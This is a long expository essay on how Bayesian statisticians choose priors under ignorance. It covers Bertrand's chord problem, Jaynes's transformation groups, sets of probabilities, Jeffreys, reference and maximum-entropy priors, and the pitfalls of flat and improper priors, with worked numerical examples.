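Bertrand concluded that the question was badly posed. Jaynes (1973) disagreed in *The Well-Posed Problem*. He pictured someone tossing long straws onto a circle drawn on the floor, and observed that the question does not specify the circle's size or exact position. If the question has a definite answer, that answer cannot depend on either.

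Take size first. A straw that hits a small circle inside a larger one with the same centre has the same midpoint in both. Let the larger circle have radius R. If the small circle is to look just like a scaled-down version of the large one, the probability that the midpoint lies within a distance r of the centre must be

(r/R)^q

for some positive number q. The chord is longer than the triangle's side when its midpoint is within R/2 of the centre, so the answer is (1/2)^q. This already excludes 1/3, because the distribution behind that answer does not have this form. The answers 1/2 and 1/4 correspond to q = 1 and q = 2.

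The distribution should not depend on the circle's exact position. If the chords' midpoints were spread evenly over the area of one circle, they would not be spread evenly over a second circle slightly to one side. Only q = 1 gives the same distribution for both, so the answer is 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, tested this by tossing broom straws from a standing position at a five-inch circle. The lengths of the 128 resulting chords fitted the prediction closely. Jaynes argued that any other result would take great skill, since the thrower would have to produce different patterns on neighbouring circles.

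Jaynes argued that the principle of indifference should apply to whole problems, not to events. Two people who face the same problem with the same information must give the same answer, and that answer cannot depend on anything the problem leaves unspecified.

Critics say that this only moves the choice elsewhere. R-bloggers' *failures and uses of Jaynes’ principle of transformation groups* (2015) summarizes Alon Drory's objection that the requirement about position concerns how the straws are thrown, and that they could be thrown in other ways. For example, one could stick each straw on a dart and throw the dart. If the darts land evenly over the circle and each straw points in a random direction, the probability is about 0.61 for a circle of any size in any place. The broom-straw experiment shows what happens when people toss straws in the ordinary way, but Bertrand's question did not mention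 tossing straws.

The same kind of reasoning can give an answer for the square. Someone who knows only that a length is positive should have the same density whether she measures in centimetres or inches, which requires a density proportional to 1/length. Ranges whose ends are in the same ratio then have equal probability. The ranges from 1 to 2 cm and from 2 to 4 cm get ½ each, and so do the areas from 1 to 4 cm² and from 4 to 16 cm².

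This removes the conflict between length and area, but the argument assumes that she starts out knowing nothing about the size. Once she knows the limits, a flat density also stays flat when the units change, because 1 to 4 cm becomes 10 to 40 mm. The answer also depends on which length she reasons about. Suppose somebody cuts a 5 cm wire in two and uses one piece as the side of the square. The other piece is also between 1 and 4 cm long, and a density proportional to 1/length for that piece gives only a 21% probability that the side is below 2 cm.

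Jaynes admitted that he did not see how to apply his method to some problems. In one, a mixture of water and wine is known to be at least half wine, and the goal is to find the probability that it is at least three-quarters wine. A flat prior on the proportion of wine gives 1/2, while a flat prior on the ratio of water to wine gives 1/3. Jaynes suspected that such a problem leaves so much unspecified that no answer can meet all the requirements.

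### Are the symmetries real?

In 2010, the philosopher Roger White defended the principle of indifference by arguing that the paradoxes attributed to it arise from judgments about the evidence that are inconsistent before anyone turns them into probabilities.

His argument can be adapted to the square. Suppose the evidence supports a side of 1 to 2 cm and a side of 2 to 3 cm equally well. Suppose it also supports an area of 1 to 4 cm² and an area of 4 to 7 cm² equally well. A side of 1 to 2 cm is equivalent to an area of 1 to 4 cm², and a side of 2 to 3 cm to an area of 4 to 9 cm². So the evidence must support an area of 4 to 7 cm² and an area of 4 to 9 cm² equally well, which is absurd if an area between 7 and 9 cm² is a real possibility. The argument doesn't use credences or the principle of indifference, so at least one of the two judgments of equal support must be false.

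If White is right, the principle is consistent. It requires equal credence when the evidence is symmetrical, and people can be wrong about whether it is. But the principle is then less useful, because the person with the square can't use it to decide which judgment to give up. Zabell describes a similar retreat in the nineteenth century, when Johannes von Kries and others required positive knowledge that the alternatives were balanced, as with a well-made die. He thinks the best versions of that rule come close to the claim that alternatives are equally probable when we judge them to be.

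### A set of probabilities

Perhaps a single prior cannot express ignorance. Keynes compared an urn holding equal numbers of black and white balls with one holding them in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing white seems to be ½ for both, but much more evidence supports the first ½. Keynes called this a difference in the weight of the evidence.

The shape of a prior can represent part of this difference, as it did for the two people who both gave heads a credence of 0.5. But before any draw, someone with a flat prior on the proportion in the second urn should be equally willing to bet on either urn, and many people aren't. Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961 that reasonable people may prefer to bet on the known urn whichever colour wins the prize. No single credence fits this preference, because white and black in the second urn would both need a probability below ½.

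On the alternative view, an ignorant person's opinion is a set of probabilities. For the first urn, the set contains only ½. For the second, it may contain every value between 0.3 and 0.7, or even between 0 and 1. When evidence arrives, she conditionalizes each probability in the set separately. The statistician Peter Walley, who developed the theory in detail in 1991, interpreted the two ends of the range as prices. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if a white ball is drawn. With a range of 0.3 to 0.7, she will buy the ticket for anything below $30 and sell it for anything above $70, but she is not committed to doing either at prices in between.

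The philosopher James Joyce supports sets of priors because he thinks credences should be no more definite than the evidence, a reason that doesn't depend on betting. He holds that even a flat prior contains definite opinions for which an ignorant person has no evidence. For example, a flat prior on a coin's chance of heads implies a probability of 60/101 that the next 100 tosses will give from 20 to 79 heads. Sets can also remove the problem of the square. The set of all priors on the side is the same as the set of all priors on the area, so there is no need to choose between them.

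A range of credences makes some decisions harder. Suppose the person with the range 0.3 to 0.7 can take a bet that wins $15 if the ball is black and loses $10 if it is white, and then a second bet with the colours reversed. Each bet has a positive expected value under some credences in her range and a negative one under others, so she may refuse both, even though together they pay $5 for certain. Adam Elga used a pair of bets like this in 2010 to argue that credences should be single numbers. A defender of ranges can answer that she should evaluate the bets together if she knows both are coming, but this requires a decision rule in addition to the range.

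### Evidence that widens the range

Sometimes learning a fact changes every member of the set in a way that widens the range. Statisticians call this dilation, and White considers it a decisive objection. In his example, a friend knows whether some claim is true, while you have no idea, so your credences in it range from 0 to 1. She paints over both faces of a fair coin, then writes the claim on one side and its denial on the other, with whichever is true on the heads side. She tosses the coin, and you see the claim facing up.

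Before the toss, your credence in heads was exactly ½. Consider a member of your set that gives the claim a probability of x. The claim faces up if it is true and the coin lands heads, or if it is false and the coin lands tails, so

P(claim faces up) = x/2 + (1 − x)/2 = ½

P(heads | claim faces up) = (x/2)/(½) = x

Since x can be anything from 0 to 1, your credence in heads now covers the whole range. If the denial had faced up, your credence would have been 1 − x, which also covers the whole range. So you know before you look that looking will leave you without a precise credence in heads, even though the coin is fair. Before looking, you would have paid $40 for a ticket worth $100 if the coin landed heads. Afterwards, by Walley's rule, you would pay nothing. Someone who started with a credence of ½ in the claim would keep a credence of ½ in heads throughout.

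Joyce replies that what you see is relevant to heads, because if the claim faces up, the coin landed heads if and only if the claim is true. You do not know which way this evidence points or how strongly. He also denies that the two possible results would leave you in the same state. A member of the set that gives the claim 0.9 moves to 0.9 for heads if the claim faces up and to 0.1 if the denial does, and the average is still ½. Only the outer limits of the set are the same in both cases. This explains how the range can widen without any error in the reasoning, but it is still odd in practice that a person might pay not to see free evidence.

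### Learning from a vacuous start

Worse, a set that allows every possible prior gives the same range of predictions however much data is collected. Suppose a coin lands heads 700 times in 1,000 tosses, and the set contains every beta prior. The posterior mean under Beta(a, b) is (a + 700)/(a + b + 1,000), which can be as close to 1 as one likes if a is large enough, or as close to 0 if b is. Every member of the set moves towards 0.7, but some move so little that the probability of heads on the next toss still ranges from 0 to 1. A million more tosses would not narrow that range. The set used to avoid choosing between length and area has the same problem.

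Walley's remedy is to limit how stubborn the members can be. In a model he published in 1996, the set contains every beta prior with the same prior sample size, k, whatever its mean. After s heads in n tosses, the probability of another head then ranges from

s/(n + k) to (s + k)/(n + k)

With k = 2, the range for the probability of heads is 0 to 1 before any tosses, 0.58 to 0.75 after 7 heads in 10, and 0.699 to 0.701 after 700 in 1,000. The version for several outcomes also avoids the difficulty with the bag of marbles. After one red marble in one draw, the range for another red is 1/3 to 1, however many other colours are on the list.

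The model still needs a value for k, and Walley recommended 1 or 2 because they gave sensible results. With either value, a person using the model has no opinion about the first toss but is fairly confident that the second will match it. Every prior in the set gives a match a probability of at least 2/3 when k = 2, and at least 3/4 when k = 1. Joyce accepts that some such opinion is unavoidable, because a person cannot learn from data without a prior view about how the data bear on the question.

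## Which rules derive a prior from the model?

Harold Jeffreys, a Cambridge geophysicist, wrote in 1931 that evidence gives a proposition only one probability, and that anyone who assigns a different one is wrong. He had changed his mind by 1955. *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules* (Kass and Wasserman, 1996) quotes him that year allowing that there might be many equally good ways to choose a starting prior, in which case scientists could settle on one by international agreement, as they do with units of measurement. When Leonard Savage, a leading subjective Bayesian, remarked that nobody had managed to define "know nothing", Jeffreys questioned whether anyone needed a definition.

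A convention needs a rule that everyone can apply in the same way. Most such rules derive a prior from the statistical model, which gives the probability of the data for each value of the parameter. Statisticians call the result a default prior because it comes from a general rule rather than from what the user knows about the case.

### Jeffreys' rule

Jeffreys' rule uses the Fisher information, which measures how well an observation separates a parameter value from its close neighbours. For a parameter θ and an observation x, it is

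I(θ) = E[(d log p(x | θ)/dθ)²] = −E[d² log p(x | θ)/dθ²]

where E is the average over the data that θ would produce. In 1946 Jeffreys proposed the prior

p(θ) ∝ √I(θ)

The square root makes the answer independent of how one describes the unknown. Suppose somebody uses another parameter, φ, for the same model. By the chain rule, the slope of log p with respect to φ is the slope with respect to θ times dθ/dφ. Squaring and averaging gives

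I(φ) = I(θ) × (dθ/dφ)², so √I(φ) = √I(θ) × |dθ/dφ|

When θ is re-expressed as φ, the result of the rule changes by the same factor as a probability density. Applying the rule to φ therefore gives the same prior as applying it to θ and then converting, which is not true of flat priors.

For one toss of a coin, let x be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Then

log p(x | θ) = x log θ + (1 − x) log(1 − θ)

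and the second derivative is −x/θ² − (1 − x)/(1 − θ)². The average of x is θ, so

I(θ) = 1/θ + 1/(1 − θ) = 1/[θ(1 − θ)]

The square root is θ^(−½) × (1 − θ)^(−½), which is the shape of Beta(½, ½). A flat density on Fisher's angle gave the same prior.

The density is higher near 0 and 1 because the same amount of data can distinguish closer values there. After 100 tosses, the standard error of the observed proportion is 0.05 for a fair coin, but 0.01 for a coin that lands heads one time in a hundred. A narrow range around 0.01 therefore holds about five times as many distinguishable values as an equally wide range around 0.5, and Jeffreys' prior gives it about five times the probability.

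Suppose ten patients have a new operation and none of them dies. The flat prior gives a posterior mean risk of death of 1/12, or 0.083, and Jeffreys' prior gives 0.5/11, or 0.045. A hospital planning 1,000 operations would therefore expect 83 deaths under the flat prior and 45 under Jeffreys' prior. A surgeon would know enough about similar operations to improve on both estimates.

### Scales and improper priors

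The rule gives a different kind of answer for a scale, such as the standard deviation σ of a set of measurement errors. If the errors are normal with mean zero, then

log p(x | σ) = −log σ − x²/(2σ²) + constant

The second derivative is 1/σ² − 3x²/σ⁴. The average of x² is σ², so the Fisher information is 2/σ² and the prior is proportional to 1/σ. *Prior Distributions for Objective Bayesian Analysis* (Consonni, Fouskakis and colleagues, 2018) derives the same prior from a change of units, the argument that gave 1/length for the side of the square.

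The function 1/σ is not a probability distribution, because the total area under it is infinite. The area between 1 and 10 is about 2.3, and so is the area between 10 and 100, between 100 and 1,000, and so on. A function with infinite total area that is used as a prior is called an improper prior. The flat prior for a normal mean is also improper, because it has the same height from minus infinity to infinity.

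Bayes' theorem can still be applied formally with an improper prior. One multiplies the prior by the likelihood and, if the product has a finite total, rescales it so that the total is 1. With a flat prior on average blood pressure, n patients averaging ȳ give a normal posterior with mean ȳ and standard deviation s/√n. The doctor's earlier formula gives the same result when her prior sample size is zero.

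*Non-informative priors do not exist* (Irony and Singpurwalla, 1997) is a dialogue with José Bernardo, a statistician who devised one of the main rules. He thinks nobody should interpret improper priors as probabilities. He sees them as positive functions that produce posteriors, and says they are improper only because statisticians find unlimited ranges convenient. Nobody believes that an average blood pressure could be a trillion, so one could cut the range off somewhere sensible. He adds that if an improper prior leads to a bad posterior, cutting off the prior's range will usually produce one that is just as bad.

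### Several parameters

For a model with several parameters, Jeffreys' general rule takes the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information matrix. Jeffreys disliked some of the results. When both the mean and the standard deviation σ of a normal distribution are unknown, the rule gives 1/σ². If the rule is extended to several groups with a common σ, 30 observations leave no more uncertainty about each mean when there are ten means to estimate than when there is one. He therefore recommended applying the rule to σ alone, which gives 1/σ.

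Berger (2025), in *Counterexamples that helped to shape the objective Bayesian philosophy*, calls the general rule "great" for one parameter and "bad in higher dimensions". One of his examples comes from Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott in 1948. Suppose a laboratory measures each of 1,000 blood samples twice to find out how precise its machine is. Each sample has its own unknown true value, but two readings of the same sample differ only because of the machine's errors, so 1,000 pairs should be enough to estimate the error variance precisely. Under the general rule, however, the posterior concentrates around half the true variance, and measuring more samples doesn't correct this. The prior contains a factor of 1/σ for every unknown true value, so its bias towards small errors grows as fast as the amount of data.

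Setting the means aside fixes this example, but not Berger's other one, which has no means. For a quantity with many categories, Jeffreys' prior adds ½ to the count in each, so with 1,000 categories it has as much weight as 500 observations. If two of three observations fall in the same category, that category's estimated probability is 2.5/503, or about 0.005, while the 998 empty categories have a combined probability of 99%. Kass and Wasserman concluded in their review that trusting any default prior is dangerous when the sample is small relative to the number of parameters.

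### Reference priors

In 1979 Bernardo proposed choosing the prior that lets the data teach the most. The gain from seeing data x is the distance between the posterior and the prior, measured by

∫ p(θ | x) log[p(θ | x)/p(θ)] dθ

which one then averages over the data that the prior predicts. Somebody who already knows a lot has little to gain, so a prior with a large expected gain leaves a lot of information missing.

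A single toss shows why the experiment has to be a long one. The prior that gains most from one toss puts ½ on a two-headed coin and ½ on a two-tailed coin, because the toss then settles the question completely. Nobody wants that as a default. Bernardo therefore imagined repeating the experiment without limit. For one parameter and a large number n of repetitions, the expected gain is approximately

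½ log(n/2πe) + ∫ p(θ) log[√I(θ)/p(θ)] dθ

The choice of prior affects only the integral, which is largest when p(θ) is proportional to √I(θ). So Bernardo's rule gives Jeffreys' prior in ordinary problems with one parameter. Bernardo's rule also works in some problems where the Fisher information does not exist. For example, if a bus is equally likely to arrive at any moment up to an unknown limit θ, the rule gives a prior proportional to 1/θ.

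With several parameters, the user must say which one matters most. Bernardo and James Berger extended the method to handle the others one at a time, in order of importance. In the laboratory example, putting the machine's precision first gives a prior proportional to 1/σ, and the posterior then settles on the true variance. But the prior changes with the question. Someone who wants to know the ratio μ/σ in a normal model, and not μ or σ separately, gets a prior proportional to

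1/[σ√(2 + μ²/σ²)]

when she writes the model in terms of μ/σ and σ.

Bernardo defends this with the marginalization paradox, discovered in the early 1970s. Under the usual 1/σ prior, the posterior for μ/σ depends on the data only through one summary number, and the distribution of that number depends only on μ/σ. Someone given only that number should therefore be able to reach the same posterior from some prior on μ/σ. Mervyn Stone and Philip Dawid proved that no such prior exists. Bernardo takes this to show that a single default prior cannot serve every question about a model.

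The drawback is that the answers may be inconsistent with one another. In the example with 1,000 categories, the reference prior for one category's probability is Beta(½, ½), whatever the number of other categories. The category with two of the three observations now gets a sensible 2.5/4, or 0.625. But each empty category, considered in turn, gets 0.5/4, or 0.125, and the 1,000 estimates add up to about 126, when they should add up to 1. In 2015 Berger, Bernardo and Dongchu Sun proposed ways to find one overall prior for situations that need it.

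*Reference Analysis* presents reference priors as consensus standards for scientific communication, not as approximations to a scientist's beliefs. This partly addresses the complaint about coherence, since each of the 1,000 estimates answers a separate question. But a person who has to act on all the probabilities together still needs a single prior.

### Matching priors

Another approach judges a prior by how often its credible intervals contain the true value. If true values were drawn from the prior, its 95% credible intervals would contain them 95% of the time on average. A matching prior is meant to achieve this rate, at least approximately, for every fixed true value, which is what frequentists require of a 95% confidence interval.

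With a flat prior for a normal mean, the mean falls below its 95% posterior upper limit in exactly 95% of repeated samples. For other models with one parameter, B. L. Welch and H. W. Peers showed in 1963 that Jeffreys' prior comes closest to this match in large samples. The error in the frequency shrinks in proportion to 1/n with Jeffreys' prior, where n is the sample size, but only in proportion to 1/√n with most other priors. A hundred times as much data therefore reduces the error about a hundredfold with Jeffreys' prior, compared with about tenfold with most others.

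*The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis* (Berger, 2004) describes a test of this on the screening problem. A psychiatrist, Douglas Mossman, wanted an interval for the probability that a patient with a positive result has the disease, when the prevalence, the sensitivity and the false positive rate are all estimates. Berger suggested giving each of the three a Beta(½, ½) prior, drawing 10,000 sets of values from the posteriors, and calculating the probability of disease for each set. The interval is the middle 95% of these probabilities.

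They then simulated studies that based each estimate on 20 people. When the true values were 50%, 90% and 10%, the interval lay entirely above the truth in 2.8% of studies and entirely below it in 2.4%, close to the ideal 2.5% on each side. The interval from a standard frequentist method missed the truth on one side in 0.04% of studies and on the other in 4.4%.

The match can fail badly in small samples when an event is rare. If an operation kills one patient in 1,000, a study of ten patients will almost always record no deaths. The flat prior's 95% interval, which leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end, then starts at 0.0023 and misses the true risk of 0.001. Jeffreys' interval starts at 0.00005 and contains it. But Jeffreys' interval would miss a risk of one in 100,000 every time, so even this prior matches only roughly.

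### Maximum entropy

The physicist Edwin Jaynes, who tossed straws at Bertrand's circle, proposed a rule for cases where one knows an average. It selects the distribution with the highest entropy,

−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

among all those that agree with what one knows. Entropy is greatest when the probabilities are equal, so without any information the rule gives the same answer as the principle of indifference.

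His standard illustration, which van Enk (2014) discusses in *The Brandeis Dice Problem and Statistical Mechanics*, is a die whose rolls average 4.5 instead of the usual 3.5. To maximize the entropy while holding the average fixed, the logarithm of pᵢ must be a straight line in i. The probabilities then have the form

pᵢ ∝ rⁱ

and an average of 4.5 requires r = 1.449. A six becomes about six times as probable as a one.

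Many other distributions also average 4.5. The die might show only fours and fives, but someone who assumed that would be claiming much more than she knows. The rule also offers some protection against a bad guess. If a forecaster's penalty is −log pᵢ when face i comes up, the maximum entropy forecast has the same expected penalty under every distribution that averages 4.5, and no other forecast has a lower worst-case expected penalty.

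The prior that maximum entropy gives depends on how one lists the outcomes, as with the principle of indifference. Grunwald (2000), in *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through*, uses a game to distinguish different ways of applying the rule, and argues that this distinction avoids the problem in many cases. For a continuous quantity, one must also choose a starting density to measure entropy against, which Kass and Wasserman think is almost as hard as choosing a prior.

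Another objection is that the rule can conflict with conditionalization. Kass and Wasserman give an example from the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld. Suppose a person knows only that the expected roll of a die is 3.5, so she gives each face a probability of 1/6. She then learns that the roll was odd. She can conditionalize, or she can maximize entropy again with both pieces of information.

| Probability of each face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
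|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 4.5, maximum entropy | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Average of 3.5, then odd: conditionalizing | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Average of 3.5 and odd: maximizing again | 0.22 | 0 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.47 | 0 |

A defender can answer that 3.5 was her expectation before she learned that the roll was odd. Conditionalizing lowers it to 3, and she has no reason to keep it at 3.5. On this view she should use maximum entropy once, to get a prior, and conditionalize from then on.

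That answer doesn't cover a person who learns the average itself. In 1971 Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony showed that she faces a more general difficulty, which the die illustrates. She initially gives the faces 3 and 4 a combined probability of 1/3. If she later learns that the average is 4.5, the rule lowers this to 0.28, and every other average except 3.5 also lowers it. But if she plans to conditionalize, her present probability must equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have later. Since those are never above 1/3, their average can be 1/3 only if she is already certain that she will learn 3.5.

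Tribus and Motroni (1972) replied in *Comments on the paper "Jaynes's maximum entropy prescription and probability theory"* that the result agrees with Bayes' theorem rather than contradicting it. Shimony (1973) rejected another defence and extended the criticism in *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities*. The rule is safest when a person knows the average from the start. If she learned it by rolling the die, she can put a prior on the chances of the six faces and conditionalize on the rolls.

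### The stopping rule

Jeffreys' prior has its own conflict with ordinary Bayesian reasoning. Suppose a researcher tosses a coin and gets nine tails and then a head. She may have planned ten tosses or planned to stop at the first head. The probability of this sequence is θ(1 − θ)⁹ either way, so a fixed prior would give the same posterior under both plans.

Under Jeffreys' rule the plan matters, because the Fisher information is an average over everything that might have happened. Ten planned tosses carry ten times the information of one, which leaves the shape of the prior unchanged at Beta(½, ½). If she stops at the first head, she will need 1/θ tosses on average, so the information is

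1/[θ(1 − θ)] × 1/θ = 1/[θ²(1 − θ)]

and the prior is proportional to θ^(−1) × (1 − θ)^(−½). This prior is improper, and it gives more weight to small values of θ. The posterior mean is 1.5/11, or 0.136, if she planned ten tosses, and 1/10.5, or 0.095, if she planned to stop at the first head.

This troubles people who accept the likelihood principle, which holds that all the information an experiment provides about θ is in the likelihood of the data actually observed. In 1962 Allan Birnbaum derived it from two ideas that most statisticians accepted. One is that a summary which loses no information about θ is as good as the full data. The other is that only the experiment actually performed matters. Berger illustrates this with an employee who receives at random either a new instrument, with error variance 1, or an old one, with variance 3. Once the employee knows which instrument it was,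 the report should give that instrument's variance, not the average of 2. Critics say that tosses the researcher might have made but didn't are likewise irrelevant.

Bernardo replies that a reference posterior is what one could conclude if the data dominated one's prior knowledge. A different experiment can dominate different knowledge, so the prior should change with the experiment. This is consistent, but it gives up the idea that the prior describes an opinion about the coin, because a researcher's opinion about a coin does not depend on when she intends to stop tossing it.

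Liu (2026), in *Inferential Models*, gives a related example in which the order of the data matters. The aim is to estimate the correlation ρ between two measurements whose means and variances are known. The sums and the differences of each pair are independent and together contain all the data. If an analyst applies Jeffreys' rule to the sums and then updates on the differences, the prior is proportional to 1/(1 + ρ). If she starts with the differences, it is proportional to 1/(1 − ρ), and if she uses all the data together, it is proportional to √(1 + ρ²)/(1 − ρ²). These priors lead to three different posteriors from the same data. Analysts usually apply the rule once, to the whole experiment, which avoids the ambiguity only if they agree on what the whole experiment is.

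### Newer rules

Statisticians are still proposing rules. Cristiano Villa and Stephen Walker devised loss-based priors for parameters that can take only separate values. They ask how much worse predictions would be if one removed the true value and had to use its closest substitute. If u(θ) is that loss, measured in the same way as Bernardo's information gain, the prior is

p(θ) ∝ exp[u(θ)] − 1

Suppose a coin's chance of heads must be 0.5, 0.6 or 0.9. The first two values are good substitutes for each other, but neither is a good substitute for 0.9. For a single toss, the losses from leaving out 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 are 0.0204, 0.0201 and 0.226, so the prior gives 0.9 a probability of 86% and each of the others 7%. Few people would say this prior expresses ignorance, but it does make it hard to miss 0.9, the value with the largest loss.

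With a continuous parameter, removing a single value causes no loss, because other values lie arbitrarily close to it. In *The General Formulation of Loss-Based Priors for Parameter Spaces*, Villa (2026) instead removes a small region around each value. He states that this gives Jeffreys' prior when there is one parameter. However, the loss he derives is proportional to I(θ), and putting it directly into the formula gives I(θ) rather than its square root, so the match needs a further argument. With several parameters, the user has to choose the shape of the region, and different shapes lead to different priors. Villa accepts that his method gives a class of candidate priors rather than a unique one.

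Arnold Zellner's maximal data information prior, an older rule, maximizes the average information in the data distribution compared with the information in the prior. This aim sounds reasonable, but it can produce a prior that is useless in practice. For a coin, the rule gives a density proportional to θ^θ × (1 − θ)^(1−θ). After no successes in ten trials, the posterior mean is about 0.072, between the flat prior's answer and Jeffreys'.

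Ramos, Quispe and colleagues (2025) applied Zellner's rule to a model for the lifetimes of machine parts in *Objective Bayesian inference for the Dhillon distribution*. The model has a shape parameter β and a scale parameter θ, and the rule gives a prior proportional to β × θ^(1/β). As θ grows, the likelihood of n observed lifetimes falls like 1/θⁿ, but when β is small the prior rises faster than the likelihood falls. Their product has an infinite total, so there is no posterior. Ramos and colleagues prove this for every sample size.

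Jeffreys' rule gives the prior 1/(βθ) for the same model, and the posterior exists once two parts have failed at different times. In simulations with 20 lifetimes, the posterior's 95% intervals contained the true value between 93.7% and 94.3% of the time. Liu thinks posteriors from formal priors should be trusted only after checks of this kind, because the rule that produced the prior cannot guarantee that the posterior is reliable.

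## When do flat and vague priors mislead?

A flat or very wide prior has little effect on the conclusion when the data are precise and the model has few parameters, as when weighing a parcel on a kitchen scale. When the data are noisy or the model has many parameters, such a prior can strongly favor values that nobody considers likely. Many analysts skip the formal rules for choosing a prior and use a vague one for whatever parameters their model has, because they expect the data to determine the conclusion.

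### One standard error above zero

Suppose a trial estimates the effect of a treatment, θ, as 1 unit with a standard error of 1. Under a flat prior, the posterior is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so

P(θ > 0) = Φ(1) = 0.84

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal quantity falls below z. That is odds of 5 to 1 that the treatment does some good. Yet if it did nothing at all, chance alone would produce an estimate at least this far from zero in 32% of trials.

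The statistician Andrew Gelman complains about this example in a blog post, *What's wrong with Bayes*. He writes that anyone who kept offering 5-to-1 bets on such evidence would soon go bankrupt. He accepts the arithmetic but objects that a flat prior makes very large effects highly plausible, when people in many fields know that they are rare. If the prior is instead normal, centred on zero, with a standard deviation of τ standard errors, the probability becomes Φ(τ/√(1 + τ²)).

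| Prior standard deviation, in standard errors | Probability that the effect is positive | Fair odds |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (flat) | 84% | 5.3 to 1 |
| 2 | 81% | 4.4 to 1 |
| 1 | 76% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 2.1 to 1 |
| 0.25 | 60% | 1.5 to 1 |

If true effects vary as in the last row, someone who stakes $5 to win $1 on each such estimate will lose about $1.40 per bet on average.

The last row resembles a real case, in which a sociologist reported that 56% of the children of the most attractive parents in a survey were girls, compared with 48% of other parents' children. A more careful analysis gave a p-value of about 0.2. With a flat prior, that result implies a 90% probability that attractive parents are more likely to have girls. But known influences on the sex ratio, such as the mother's age, shift the percentage of girls by less than half a point. A prior that takes this into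 account gives a probability of roughly 60%.

A reader called Richard defended the flat prior in the comments on Gelman's post. He imagined using a micrometer to measure an object that looks about an inch long, with errors thousands of times smaller than the uncertainty of the naked eye. If the reading is one standard error above an inch, 5 to 1 are fair odds that the object is longer than an inch. He also found that a flat prior limited to the range from −10 to 10 gives nearly the same answer, so the infinite range does not explain the result. Another reader pointed out that an estimate of 1 fits a true effect of 2 just as well as zero.

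Gelman replied that anyone who would actually take the bet can reasonably use the flat prior. The micrometer's user would take it, because before measuring she had no reason to expect the length to match an inch to within a few thousandths of a millimetre. Most researchers who study small effects with noisy data have reason to expect an effect close to zero, but they leave that expectation out of the calculation.

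### A wide prior on the log-odds

A prior that looks vague on one scale can be extreme on another. Statisticians often model a probability p through its log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], which can take any value. A normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 seems to allow for everything. But p is below 1% or above 99% whenever the log-odds are more than 4.6 from zero, and this prior gives that a probability of

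2 × [1 − Φ(0.46)] = 0.65

A wide prior can put only 17% of its weight between p = 10% and p = 90%. Simpson (2021), in *Priors*, dismisses the idea that a wider prior contains less information, and suggests simulating from a prior like this one and trying to "explain how that is uninformative."

The effect on a conclusion can be large. For the ten patients who all survived a new operation, a flat prior on the risk of death gives a posterior probability of about 1% that the risk is below 1 in 1,000. The normal prior on the log-odds gives 63%, and if the analyst raises its standard deviation to 100 to be more cautious, the probability rises to 97%. Ten patients are too few to establish that an operation is that safe, so nearly all of the confidence comes from the prior.

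### Posteriors that do not exist

If the standard deviation grows without limit, the prior on the log-odds becomes flat. For the chance of survival, θ, this corresponds to

p(θ) ∝ 1/[θ(1 − θ)]

which statisticians call Haldane's prior, after the biologist. It is improper, and in the notation for beta distributions it would be Beta(0, 0), a prior worth no observations at all. After s successes and f failures, with at least one of each, the posterior is Beta(s, f), and its mean is exactly the observed proportion.

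After ten successes and no failures, however, the prior times the likelihood is θ⁹/(1 − θ). The area under this curve from 0 to 1 − δ grows like log(1/δ) as δ shrinks, so the total area is infinite and no rescaling can bring it to 1. Statisticians call this an improper posterior, and it cannot be used to calculate a posterior mean, interval or probability.

Replacing Haldane's prior with a proper one that looks almost the same, such as Beta(ε, ε) with a tiny ε, makes the answer depend on an arbitrary constant. The estimated risk of death after ten survivals is then ε/(10 + 2ε), which is about 1 in 1,000 if ε is 0.01 and 1 in 100,000 if ε is 0.0001. Berger warns that a vague proper prior "can only hide—not solve—the problem". Cutting off the parameter's range has the same defect, because the answer may change greatly when the analyst doubles the limits.

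The mistake is easy to miss in a complicated model. Analysts usually explore such a model by drawing random values from the posterior, and the program may run normally even when there is no posterior to draw from. Bernardo told Irony and Singpurwalla that unsuspecting users had obtained "nice pictures of posterior distributions that do not exist".

### The marginalization paradox

An improper prior can also give a proper posterior that conflicts with the rest of probability theory. Philip Dawid, Mervyn Stone and James Zidek published a long study of such conflicts in 1973, including the one about the ratio μ/σ that led Bernardo to use a different prior for each question. Their later paper, *Paradox, simple inconsistency, or serious pathology?*, gives a simpler case, which we can picture with light bulbs.

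Suppose brand B bulbs last on average either as long as brand A bulbs or ten times as long, with even odds, and that both brands fail at a constant rate. A statistician tests one bulb of each brand, but her clock runs at an unknown speed. It reads x when the A bulb fails and y when the B bulb fails. Let θ be the ratio of B's average life to A's, either 1 or 10, and φ the rate at which B bulbs fail per tick of the clock. She knows nothing about φ, gives it a flat prior from 0 to infinity, and integrates it out:

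∫ θφ² exp[−φ(θx + y)] dφ = 2θ/(θx + y)³ ∝ θ/(θ + z)³, where z = y/x

Her conclusion about θ depends only on z, the ratio of the two readings. A colleague who hears nothing but z can use its probability density, which does not involve the clock's speed:

p(z | θ) = θ/(θ + z)²

If the readings are equal, z is 1. Her colleague then gives a probability of 75% that the brands last equally long. She gives 94%, although she too has used only z. This disagreement could not have happened if her prior for φ had been proper.

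The colleague is right in a practical sense. If somebody simulated many pairs of bulbs and kept those with a ratio near 1, the brands would be equal in about 75% of them, whatever the clock's speed. Stone and colleagues offer increasingly large bets against anyone who uses her posterior. She could avoid the conflict in this example by using the prior 1/φ, the usual default for a scale, but that default fails elsewhere, as with the ratio μ/σ. After hearing the 1973 paper, Lindley concluded that statisticians should stop using improper priors.

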